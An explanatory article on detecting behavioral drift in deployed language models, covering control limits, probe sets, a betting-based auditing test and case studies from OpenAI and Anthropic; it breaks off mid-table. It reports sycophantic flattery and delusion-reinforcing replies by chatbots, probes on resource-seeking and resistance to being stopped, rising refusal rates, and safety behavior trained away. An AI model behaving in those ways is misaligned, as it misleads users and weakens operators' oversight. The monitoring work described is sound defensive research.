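# Behavioral Drift in Deployed AI Models as a Reason to Intervene When No Rule Is Broken

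## How drift differs from breaking a rule

Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI model tends to behave, measured against its own earlier behavior. A language model can drift when its developer ships an update, or when a business retrains it for one task and changes its behavior on others. The model's public name may stay the same. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which proposes a mathematical psychology for AI systems, mentions models that invent fewer facts after a change but refuse more requests.

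Checking a model's replies against its developer's policies is different from looking for drift, because a model can drift considerably while every reply complies.

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's assistant refused 8 of every 100 requests in March and 10 of every 100 in April. The policy lets the assistant decline whenever it lacks information or a question calls for a pharmacist, and every refusal in both months met one of those conditions. A rule checker, meaning any person or program that compares single replies with the policy, would therefore report no violations in either month. But two more customers in every 100 left without an answer in April, possibly without anyone having decided that they should.

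A rule violation is a single output or action that breaks a stated policy, whatever the model usually does, so one reply is enough to establish it. Drift is a difference between earlier and later sets of replies, so establishing it requires a baseline, which is an earlier record of the model's normal behavior, including its normal variation. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?"

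The US standards institute NIST treats drift and rule-breaking separately. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues place drift under functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended, and adherence to laws, standards and directives under compliance monitoring.

The difference also shows up in arithmetic. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, build a baseline by sending a model the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, and sorting the replies into kinds. The baseline is then a list of shares, p. A later round of sampling gives a second list, q, and one measure of the gap between them is the total variation distance:

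D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … )

The distance runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Suppose the pharmacy assistant was given the same set of requests in March and April. In March it gave 80% full answers, 12% partial answers and 8% refusals, and in April it gave 74%, 16% and 10%. The distance is half the sum of the changes (6 + 4 + 2 points), or 0.06. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also define the total share of replies that are of kinds someone has marked as undesirable. If "undesirable" means "breaks the policy", that share is zero in both months. As they point out for a closely related measure, the size of a change does not show whether it is good or bad.

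The baseline has to include normal variation because an unchanged model still answers differently from one occasion to the next. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked 40 model configurations the same questions twice. On questions testing whether a model would turn down resources or powers beyond what its task required, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds, although nothing had changed. Such variation belongs to the baseline and is not drift, even though *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls it "baseline behavioural drift".

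### Where a change can come from

A refusal rate measured on live traffic depends on the requests as well as the model. Suppose the pharmacy assistant refuses 35% of questions about medicines and 5% of everything else. When medicine questions make up a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate is 8%. If a flu season raises their share to a sixth, the overall rate rises to 10%, even though the assistant treats each kind of question as it did before.

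In Xie's notation, each reply is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on what has happened so far. Replies can therefore change because the prompts change or because the distribution that turns prompts into replies changes. A monitor can rule out a change in prompts by using a probe set, a fixed collection of prompts given to the model repeatedly. But the distribution also depends on the model, the rule for picking words, the search system that supplies documents and the conditions of deployment, and a probe set alone cannot separate their effects.

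One of Kaplan's experiments shows how much a model's behavior depends on the conditions it runs under. He trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on correct medical advice and another on advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on the questions about resources and powers. With reasoning switched off, the second copy gave an acceptable answer 30 points less often than the first. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. An operator who did so with the second copy would see its behavior change sharply even though its weights, the numbers that training sets, had stayed the same. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model also shifted by up to about 3 points depending on the server instance.

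Drift in the model is the change in behavior that remains after holding the requests fixed and accounting for changes to the software and instructions around the model. Separating these causes matters because restoring last month's weights will not undo an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. A developer can check its own change log for such an edit. A customer who only sends requests and reads replies usually can't, and may be able to establish only that the system as a whole behaves differently.

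### Common causes and special causes

Manufacturers faced the problem of normal variation a century ago. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked readers to write the letter a, then try to copy it exactly. No two copies come out the same, yet one person's letters can still be told apart from another's. Shewhart drew his definition of control from this. A process is in control when past experience lets people predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. A controlled process therefore still varies, and it can be predictable without being good.

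Shewhart attributed variation in a process to two kinds of causes. Chance causes, now called common causes, are the unknown influences behind the ordinary variation of an unchanged process. Assignable causes, now called special causes, are specific influences from outside the process's ordinary working that an engineer can find and remove.

Two of Shewhart's data series show why it is hard to tell by eye whether a change is due to chance. He plotted the monthly share of defective pieces for two kinds of telephone equipment. In May, inspectors found 15 defects in 498 pieces of the first kind, or 3.0%. In February, they found 3 defects in 99 pieces of the second kind, also 3.0%. Only the May figure fell outside the limits set from past experience. Much of the difference comes from sample size, since three defects in a batch of 99 can easily be bad luck. Sample size matters for the pharmacy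 assistant too. An increase from 8 refusals to 10 in 100 replies could easily be chance, but an increase from 800 to 1,000 in 10,000 is far beyond what chance would produce.

Shewhart thought that only experience could justify such limits. In tests of a new insulating material, several averages fell outside the limits. Researchers found and removed the causes, and every average in a new series then fell inside. Considerable further work found no more causes. Across about thirty products, the average share of defects fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926 as engineers tracked down the causes behind out-of-limits months. This is good evidence that an alarm in a telephone factory was worth following up, but someone still has to show that alarms lead to findable causes in language models.

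The categories of common and special causes also apply to language models. Common causes include randomness in how the model picks each word. Special causes include new weights, an edited system prompt or a broken search tool. A special cause doesn't always produce drift. The industrial standard ASTM (2021) lists a spike, a shift and a trend among the possible signs of a special cause, and a one-hour spike in refusals during a search outage leaves no lasting change. A special cause can also be beneficial, as when someone successfully improves the system.

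### Control limits and specification limits

The limits in Shewhart's charts are control limits, which are calculated from a process's own past variation, so crossing one suggests that something has changed. Specification limits come from outside the process and define which results are acceptable. JMP, a maker of statistical software, notes that control limits apply to summary figures such as an average, whereas specification limits apply to individual measurements. A developer's policy is a set of specification limits written in words, and it applies to individual replies.

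Sometimes a developer also sets a specification for a rate. Say the pharmacy chain has told its branches that the assistant will refuse fewer than 12% of requests, and past records show that the rate stays between 7% and 9% when nothing has changed. April's 10% is then within the specification, which sets what the chain will accept, but outside the control limits, which describe what the assistant normally does.

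Industrial engineers combine the two tests to sort factory processes into four states, as in SPC for Excel's *Control Limits and Specifications*. The table applies the same four states to the assistant.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Refusals stay near 8% month after month, and the policy permits each one. | The assistant invents a source in about 3% of its answers every month, and the policy forbids inventing any. |
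| **Changed** | Refusals rise from 8% to 10%, and the policy permits each one. | After an update, the assistant starts recommending doses above the printed maximum, which the policy forbids and which it hardly ever did before. |

A drift monitor won't detect the fault in the stable and unacceptable assistant, however long it persists, because the 3% of invented sources is part of the baseline. Searching for a special cause would waste effort, since no particular event produced the fault. The developer has to change the system itself. A drift monitor can also miss a single disastrous reply among a million harmless ones, since one reply barely moves an average.

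A rule checker misses a change in an assistant whose behavior is still acceptable. Writing a rule about the rate doesn't solve this, because the 12% promise is already such a rule and April's 10% satisfies it. Lowering the promise to 9% would catch April, but it would also declare 10% unacceptable, which nobody believes. With a control limit, someone still has to choose what to measure, but nobody has to decide in advance which rates are unacceptable.

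The April reading is useful because it may be a symptom of a wider change. Kaplan notes that a change to a model's parameters can alter behavior anywhere, not only on the task that prompted it. The refusals may be harmless in themselves, while whatever produced them has also affected something that no one is measuring. They may also be the only change, or even an improvement, if the assistant used to guess at doses that it now leaves to a pharmacist. The reading alone is not enough to determine which of these is true.

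The two tests often use the same data. Shewhart's monthly figures were counts of pieces that failed their specifications, and he asked whether the count had changed by more than chance would explain. A developer can likewise use the policy to identify violations and control limits to check whether violations have become more common.

### Two meanings of intervention

An intervention is any response to a drift alarm, whether investigation or correction. Investigation means finding the cause by reading a sample of the new refusals, comparing the mix of requests with last month's and going through the change log. Correction means altering, restricting or rolling back the model.

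Writers on monitoring tend not to separate investigation from correction. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger, in the words of Rao and colleagues, "corrective actions or reviews". Xie's list of possible responses to an alarm includes investigations (auditing and human review) alongside corrections (recalibration, falling back to another system and suspending a feature).

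*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, is more careful. It compares two consecutive versions of a system by the share of requests on which they choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. For the pharmacy assistant, if an update caused the rise, that share is at least 2%. It could be as high as 18%, if the new version answers everything the old one refused and refuses ten other requests in every hundred. *RADE* treats a share above zero as a list of requests to inspect, not as a failure. Some of these will be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. But inspecting a few requests needlessly takes little effort and doesn't change the service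 customers get.

Correcting drift requires more justification than investigating it. A rollback removes whatever the update improved, and it assumes that the old behavior was better, which the alarm has not shown. If the flu season explains April's refusals, a rollback would not even reduce them. The claim that drift alone justifies intervention is modest if the intervention is an afternoon of reading refusals, but it needs much more support if the intervention is an automatic rollback. Two people can argue over the claim for a long time before they notice that they have different interventions in mind.

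## Behavior changes that rule checks did not catch

The pharmacy assistant is fictional, but developers have released real changes of the same kind. In each of the five cases below, a model in public use began to behave differently and no check stopped the change. Most of the known checks were evaluations, sets of test tasks that a developer scores before a release, so they covered more than a rule checker does. All five cases became public because somebody complained or published a comparison. People don't write postmortems about harmless shifts in refusal rates, so these cases can't show how often drift is harmless.

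### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March to June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the answers that the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to the same questions through the API. GPT-4's results changed on most tasks, drastically on some.

| What GPT-4 did | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
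| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Gave an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed after removal of non-code text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answered questions that need several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answered US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 sometimes moved the other way, and its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chance explains little of these changes. In the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, several times as many as differed when Chen and colleagues ran a single version twice. An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's medical score fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

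The two rows on code show how a change of format can look like a loss of ability. In June, GPT-4 put three backticks, the marks that make a chat window display text as code, before and after its programs. The website that tested the programs couldn't run them with these marks. Once the marks were removed, the June version wrote better programs than the earlier one. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected more generally that fine-tuning, a common form of extra training that takes little compute, changes what a model does with a given prompt far more than what it is able to do.

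The drop in accuracy on prime numbers is harder to interpret. The test originally contained only primes, so "yes" was always the right answer. AI as Normal Technology added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues' paper now reports a test with 500 primes and 500 composites, on which the March version scored 84%. The two findings are compatible because the tests used different kinds of composites. AI as Normal Technology left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about two-thirds of such numbers end in an even digit or a 5. A model that rejected only those numbers and called all others prime would also score about 84%. The March version may not have worked that way, but its score alone is poor evidence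 that it could test for primes.

OpenAI checked many metrics before releasing the June version on June 13. In a July note added to its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company said that most had improved but that some tasks might have got worse. Chen and colleagues published their findings in July, about a month after the release. By then many users had been complaining for a couple of months, so some complaints began before the June version came out. Skeptics suspected that users simply notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it.

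On July 20, OpenAI extended support for the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024. It also reminded customers that they could pin a version by requesting it by its exact name, which would keep it unchanged. The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry* links the company's new tone to the complaints and the study.

OpenAI knew it had replaced its model, but a drift monitor could have helped its customers. Applications that requested plain "gpt-4" were due to switch to the June version on June 27, two weeks after the announcement. In that time, a company that ran model-written code could have tried fifty coding prompts on the new version, seen the pass rate collapse, and found the backticks that caused the failures by reading a few replies. This test requires little hindsight, because such a company already has good reason to measure whether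 the code runs. The sensible fix was to add a line of software that stripped the backticks, since pinning the March version would have meant keeping the version that was worse at coding.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes in training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

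The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some of the new replies therefore probably violated written policy, which makes this a less pure example of drift than the pharmacy assistant.

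Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were favorable and the users who had tried the update liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The New York Times gave a harsher account. According to The Decoder's summary of its reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because users came back more often. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Whichever account is right, people inside the company had noticed a change but could not point to a failed test.

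OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and watched usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided that the behavior was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat personality, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers test models early and said it would announce subtle updates as well as large ones. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trains on their feedback.

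A drift monitor that scored sycophancy would very likely have raised an alarm before the launch. Choosing that score is partly hindsight, but OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. A more general monitor might have shown that the replies had become more agreeable. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to hold back a change that users seemed to like, much the same decision it faced after the testers' comments. An alarm would have helped only if the company had already committed to investigating unexplained changes before a launch.

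The choice of baseline could also have hidden a problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a burst of puzzling emails to OpenAI's leaders in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails came weeks before the April update, so a monitor with March as its baseline would have counted whatever prompted them as normal.

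### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

In the late summer of 2025 Anthropic's Claude models got worse without any retraining. The causes were three separate faults in the systems that run the models, which McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went astray at first. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.
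- From August 25, a misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies, and some code contained syntax errors.
- In the same days, new code for choosing each next word exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

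The 16% figure understates how many people the routing error affected. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never rose above 0.18%.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations showed nothing wrong, and users noticed the problems first. Part of Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a test that scores only the final answer can miss them. The company also wasn't running its quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers used. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts that by late August developers were posting examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and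 some suspected Anthropic of secretly swapping models. Users' reports contradicted one another because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which things had gone wrong.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, dates the opening of the incident to the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing error began and about a week after the other two faults. Anthropic released fixes between September 2 and 18. It also developed evaluations that separate working systems from broken ones more reliably, and committed to running them continuously on its live servers. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty word-selection method with an exact one. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company was relying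 on more evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. His objection is fair for the compiler fault, since a test of the word-selection code alone could have checked for that error directly.

Whether a drift monitor could have detected the routing error depends mostly on how many answers it collected. Suppose a probe set normally gets 10% bad answers and every misrouted request goes wrong. The bad share then rises to 10.7% at the early misrouting rate of 0.8%, and to 24.4% at the peak rate of 16%. A common alarm threshold is three standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in a measured rate. To reach that threshold, the monitor would need about 15,600 answers at the early rate and about 40 at the peak. If only one misrouted request in ten goes wrong, which seems closer to a model that recovers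 well, it would need about 1.6 million and 3,900.

A monitor would probably have been useless for most of August. It might have raised an alarm between August 29 and 31, several days before Anthropic opened its incident, if its requests were routed like everyone else's. The stray characters would have been easy to detect because an English reply normally contains no Thai, but the idea of counting them is obvious only in hindsight.

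### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, Anthropic received more complaints, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the models.

| Start | Change | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the screen look frozen. | Users found Claude Code less intelligent. | April 7 |
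| March 26 | Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug then repeated the clearing on every later turn. | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. | April 10 |
| April 16 | A new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. | Coding quality fell. | April 20 |

Anthropic had tested all three. Its evaluations of the lower effort setting showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a good trade and explained it to users in the product. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the tool. The word limits went through weeks of internal testing, and none of the evaluations Anthropic ran showed a decline.

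Users began complaining in early March. At first Anthropic had trouble telling their reports from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff could reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Many employees were also using a different build of the program from the public one. InfoQ (2026) gives this as one reason internal use caught nothing. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. It reversed the last of the changes on April 20, 47 days after introducing the first.

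Anthropic discovered the effect of the word limits when it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before the launch. On one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the word limits. That drop is about the size of the normal variation in Kaplan's unchanged models, and the more evaluations a developer runs, the more likely it is that a score on one of them drops by chance. Still, a drop in two models is better evidence than a drop in one. Anthropic withdrew the line immediately, which was reasonable even on moderate evidence because deleting a sentence from a prompt takes little effort.

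Anthropic now has more of its staff use the exact public build. It runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continues to test the prompt line by line. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period. Anthropic also improved its automated code reviewer after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not.

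A drift monitor would have added little for the effort setting, because Anthropic already knew about the loss of quality and misjudged how much users would mind. For the word limits, a monitor with a broad enough set of coding tasks might have given warning within days, but Anthropic took only four days without one. Short, fresh test conversations would never have triggered the bug, and only someone who already suspected it would think of leaving a test session idle for an hour. Live data offered a better chance of catching it. The bug stopped Claude Code from reusing stored work between requests, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A company might track an unexplained rise in processing costs anyway, without suspecting a memory problem.

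Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so a monitor that sent its questions straight to the models would have reported that all was well.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a large change for the better while studying whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. In early October 2025 they had another model, Kimi K2, play a suggestible user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-5, through the API. They compared the results with mid-August results from an existing test, SpiralBench, which had used the same 14 opening messages. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies both times.

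In August, harmful behavior such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful behavior such as pushing back or suggesting outside help by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by about as much. GPT-4o scored about the same both times in the same comparison, so it is unlikely that a change in the simulated user or the grading caused the reversal. The exact size of the reversal is less certain, because human graders, who scored only the October conversations, put helpful behavior ahead by about 5 to 2.

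The model's name in the API was the same in both months. According to OpenAI's documentation, this name, which ends in "latest", points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so OpenAI had never promised that the model behind it would stay the same. As outsiders, Kirgis and colleagues could not see which checks the versions had passed or exactly what OpenAI had changed. They note that the company was under heavy public pressure over chatbots and delusions, including lawsuits. They published in April 2026, about six months after their tests, and report no response from OpenAI to the finding.

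Their comparison is in effect a drift monitor with two readings. These were enough to detect the change, but not to show when it happened or whether it was one sudden replacement or a series of small updates. Weekly readings could have shown both. That would have been valuable to anyone relying on the August results, which were out of date by October. It would not have justified a rollback, because a rollback would have brought back the model that reinforced delusions. The API readings may also be a poor guide to what ordinary users experienced, since in October GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT.

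Kaplan points out that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues state the resolution of their measurements, meaning the smallest change they could reliably detect. This matters little for a tenfold reversal but more for subtle changes, such as one that appeared in the fall of 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on a study that questioned Claude models every day for 29 days from mid-September. The researchers also asked each model for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated proposed reforms as less contested. Chance would produce each of these differences less than once in 10,000 tries.

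The researchers suspect that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name on those days. Sonnet 5 went back to its usual answers, so this was not drift in the sense of a lasting change. A monitor that tracked only monthly averages would have blended the six unusual days with the other 23.

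## What to measure in a model's behavior

A drift monitor compares a current measurement with an earlier one, so someone has to choose what to measure. For a language model, the measurement can come from replies to a fixed set of test prompts, from a sample of live traffic (users' requests and the model's replies), or from activations, the values the model computes internally to produce each word.

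Anyone who can send requests can run a probe set, including a customer of a closed model. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the requests can't explain a change in the answers. But a probe set covers only the behaviors its questions touch, under the conditions in which they run. Short test conversations, for example, would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that occurred only after an idle hour. Probe sets are also small, so they can miss rare faults. If a fault spoils one reply in 10,000, a thousand probe answers would have only about a one in ten chance of including an example, while a service that handles 100,000 requests a day would produce about ten a day.

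Measuring behavior in live traffic requires access to conversations, which the developer or operator has, within the limits of its privacy rules. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* warns that test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses in which a new model could misbehave. Live traffic covers whatever people actually do with the model, but only after they have done it, and real requests don't come with correct answers to check against. The mix of requests also changes, as it did for the pharmacy assistant in flu season, and a monitor has to adjust for that.

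One compromise is to save a sample of real requests, with permission, and run them through the old and new versions. This keeps the requests fixed and realistic. It works best for single questions, because a user's second message depends on the first reply, which might have been different with the new version.

Activations are available only to people who run the model themselves, in practice its developer or the users of an open model. They can reveal a change before it shows in the model's answers, but they can also change a lot when behavior has hardly changed.

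### Comparing two versions by betting

Once a monitor has answers from two versions of a model, it needs a rule for deciding whether they differ. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one for companies that keep fine-tuning a model they have already tested, and for regulators that certified a model and can reach it only through an API.

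1. Give the same prompt to the old version and the new one.
2. Score both replies for one behavior on a scale from 0 to 1. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used Perspective API, a tool whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.
3. Bet on the difference. A small neural network, trained only on earlier pairs of scores, turns each score into a number φ between −½ and ½, and learns to give higher numbers to scores typical of the old version. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new pair multiplies it by

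   (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) ÷ e^ε

   where ε is the tolerance, the amount of change that the tester is willing to ignore.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, train the network on the new pair as well and go on to the next prompt.

If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Jean Ville's 1939 theorem then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to one in 20, or 5%. The tester can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any time, whereas each extra check with an ordinary statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues compared the two approaches on three unchanged models, 24 times each. An ordinary test repeated after every 25 prompts gave four false alarms, two on each of two models, and theirs gave one. These counts agree with the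 theory but are too small to prove much.

If the versions differ, the wealth compounds. At 3% growth per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 100 prompts. A tolerance of 0.02 cuts the growth to about 1%, and the alarm takes about 310 prompts. With a tolerance above 0.03, the wealth shrinks and the alarm will probably never sound.

Testers have to choose the tolerance that separates trivial change from meaningful change, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Richter and colleagues suggest measuring a change that the tester already considers harmless and using its size as the tolerance. In one experiment, they used the distance between Meta's Llama 3 8B and the same model with different settings for picking words, which was 0.0038.

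Researchers first ran the test with no tolerance. They trained away the safety behavior of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten copies of each during the training. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for copies that differed more from the original.

The next experiment is closer to ordinary drift. Richter and colleagues trained five copies of Llama 3 on different groups of everyday tasks. None of the tasks was meant to affect toxicity, but average toxicity rose. With the tolerance at 0.0038 and 4,000 prompts, every run flagged all five copies. The most toxic copy, which was trained to describe code in words, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a copy deliberately trained to refuse less. A developer who checked only the tasks used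 in training would have missed the increase in toxicity.

A third experiment, on translation, shows how much the test's result depends on the tolerance, and that a sensible-sounding rule for setting it can treat a large gap as trivial. This time Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B that change was only 0.007, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama the change was far larger, so the tolerance was 0.06. The test then found no difference between that model and a larger Aya in up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher.

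The test needs the old version of the model, or saved replies from it, and a way to score the behavior. Richter and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable score for deception yet. The test is also not designed to find highly isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. It may also raise no alarm simply because the tester used too few prompts.

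### How small a change a probe set can detect

Kaplan designed his instrument to report how large a change it could have missed. He compares it to a laboratory scale, which people trust only after they have weighed the same object twice, weighed an object of known mass, and worked out the smallest difference the scale can detect.

Kaplan wrote questions called stems, each meant to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model paraphrased each stem six ways, and Kaplan calls each paraphrase a probe. He used 30 stems (180 probes) on self-interest, the tendency to seek extra resources or powers, and another 30 stems on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. He also used 35 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, without paraphrasing them. A separate model sorted the replies into categories. For self-interest,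 the categories were seeking the extra resource, declining it and hedging, and only declining counted as acceptable.

Paraphrases keep the result from depending on a single wording, but a model that answers one paraphrase badly is likely to answer the others badly too. In some of Kaplan's comparisons, this correlation tripled the variance, so 180 probes gave about as much information as 60 unrelated questions. He therefore treated each stem, with its six paraphrases, as one unit when calculating margins of error.

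**The null test** repeated the questions on 40 unchanged configurations. Scores typically varied by about 3 points, but the ups and downs partly canceled, leaving an average difference of 0.6 points on self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. Kaplan also had the sorting model label 600 replies again, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models, so asking more questions would improve precision much more than using a better sorting model.

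**Known doses.** To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers to 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share (the dose) of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning alone can have a large effect. With reasoning off, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower for the Qwen copy trained on correct advice than for the original model. A company that retrains a deployed model should therefore also compare the new version with the one its customers were using.

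**The minimum detectable drift.** This is the smallest true change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, using a test that gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. It equals 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many. With 30 stems on self-interest, it depended heavily on the model and its settings:

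| Setting | Usual share of acceptable answers | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | about 3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 to 8 points |
| Llama | about 63% | 8 to 11 points |

Much of the difference arises because each answer is scored as either acceptable or not, so its variance depends on the share of answers that are acceptable. If that share is p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 at 95%, 0.13 at 85% and 0.23 at 63%. To detect a 5-point change in the two noisier settings, Kaplan would need 50 to 140 stems. The 35 harmful requests are enough to detect only changes of 11 to 23 points or more. A model near 95% is easy to measure precisely, but it can improve by only about 5 points, so any improvement would be hard to detect.

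By the same formula, the pharmacy assistant's monitor would need about 3,200 independent replies from each month to detect a rise in refusals from 8% to 10% four times out of five. With 30 questions, or even 300, it would usually miss the rise.

### What reasoning kept out of the answers

Kaplan's main result is the difference in the same copies of Qwen when step-by-step reasoning is on and when it is off. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained only on correct advice. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lower doses.

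| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
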